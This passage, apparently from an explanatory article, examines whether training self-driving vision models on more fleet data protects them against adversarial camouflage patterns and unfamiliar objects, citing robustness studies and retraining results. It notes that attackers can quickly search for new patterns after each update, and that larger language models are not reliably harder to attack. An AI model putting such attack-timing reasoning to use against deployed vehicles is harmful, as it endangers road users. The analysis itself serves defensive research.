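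The models also differed in design and training method, so the formula describes a trend and doesn't isolate the effect of either factor. The best model, from Meta's DINOv2 family, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and 10.3 percent of the attacks on it succeeded. Two Google models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. This supports Tesla's effort to select useful recordings more than it supports collecting more of them.

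People still did better than the models. Six volunteers identified more than 93 percent of pictures with geometric overlays, even when the overlays were strongest. At that strength, the best models failed on about 13 percent of the pictures that people recognised.

None of these attacks used a network's gradient to search for its weaknesses, so they resemble unfamiliar scenes and spoiled images more than designed patterns. On designed patterns, Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and others, which combined scale with adversarial training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose with larger models and more data, but with a plateau near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. The study covered faint changes to small pictures, and for the reasons given above, its results may not carry over to patches. Larger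 language models have not consistently been harder to attack, which matters for cars that use a vision-language model.

The case for training on more fleet data is much stronger for unfamiliar objects than for patterns designed to mislead the software. A strange load on a lorry doesn't change in response to Tesla's training, as a designed pattern can. Once the fleet has recorded enough examples, engineers can correct the error, and it should stay corrected if they keep testing for it. The remaining failures become rarer, but a car still needs a safe response to objects that no car in the fleet has recorded.

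An attacker can search for a pattern after the company has finished training, and target whatever errors remain. Lyu and colleagues' retraining shows that a company could largely repair some networks once it had examples of a particular camouflage. But their original search took only about 20 hours on one graphics processor, so an attacker with similar access to the updated network could soon start a new search. Secrecy and frequent updates would slow the attacker down. The company would still have to discover each new pattern, retrain and test the network, and update every car, while the attacker would need only one pattern that worked until the update arrived.
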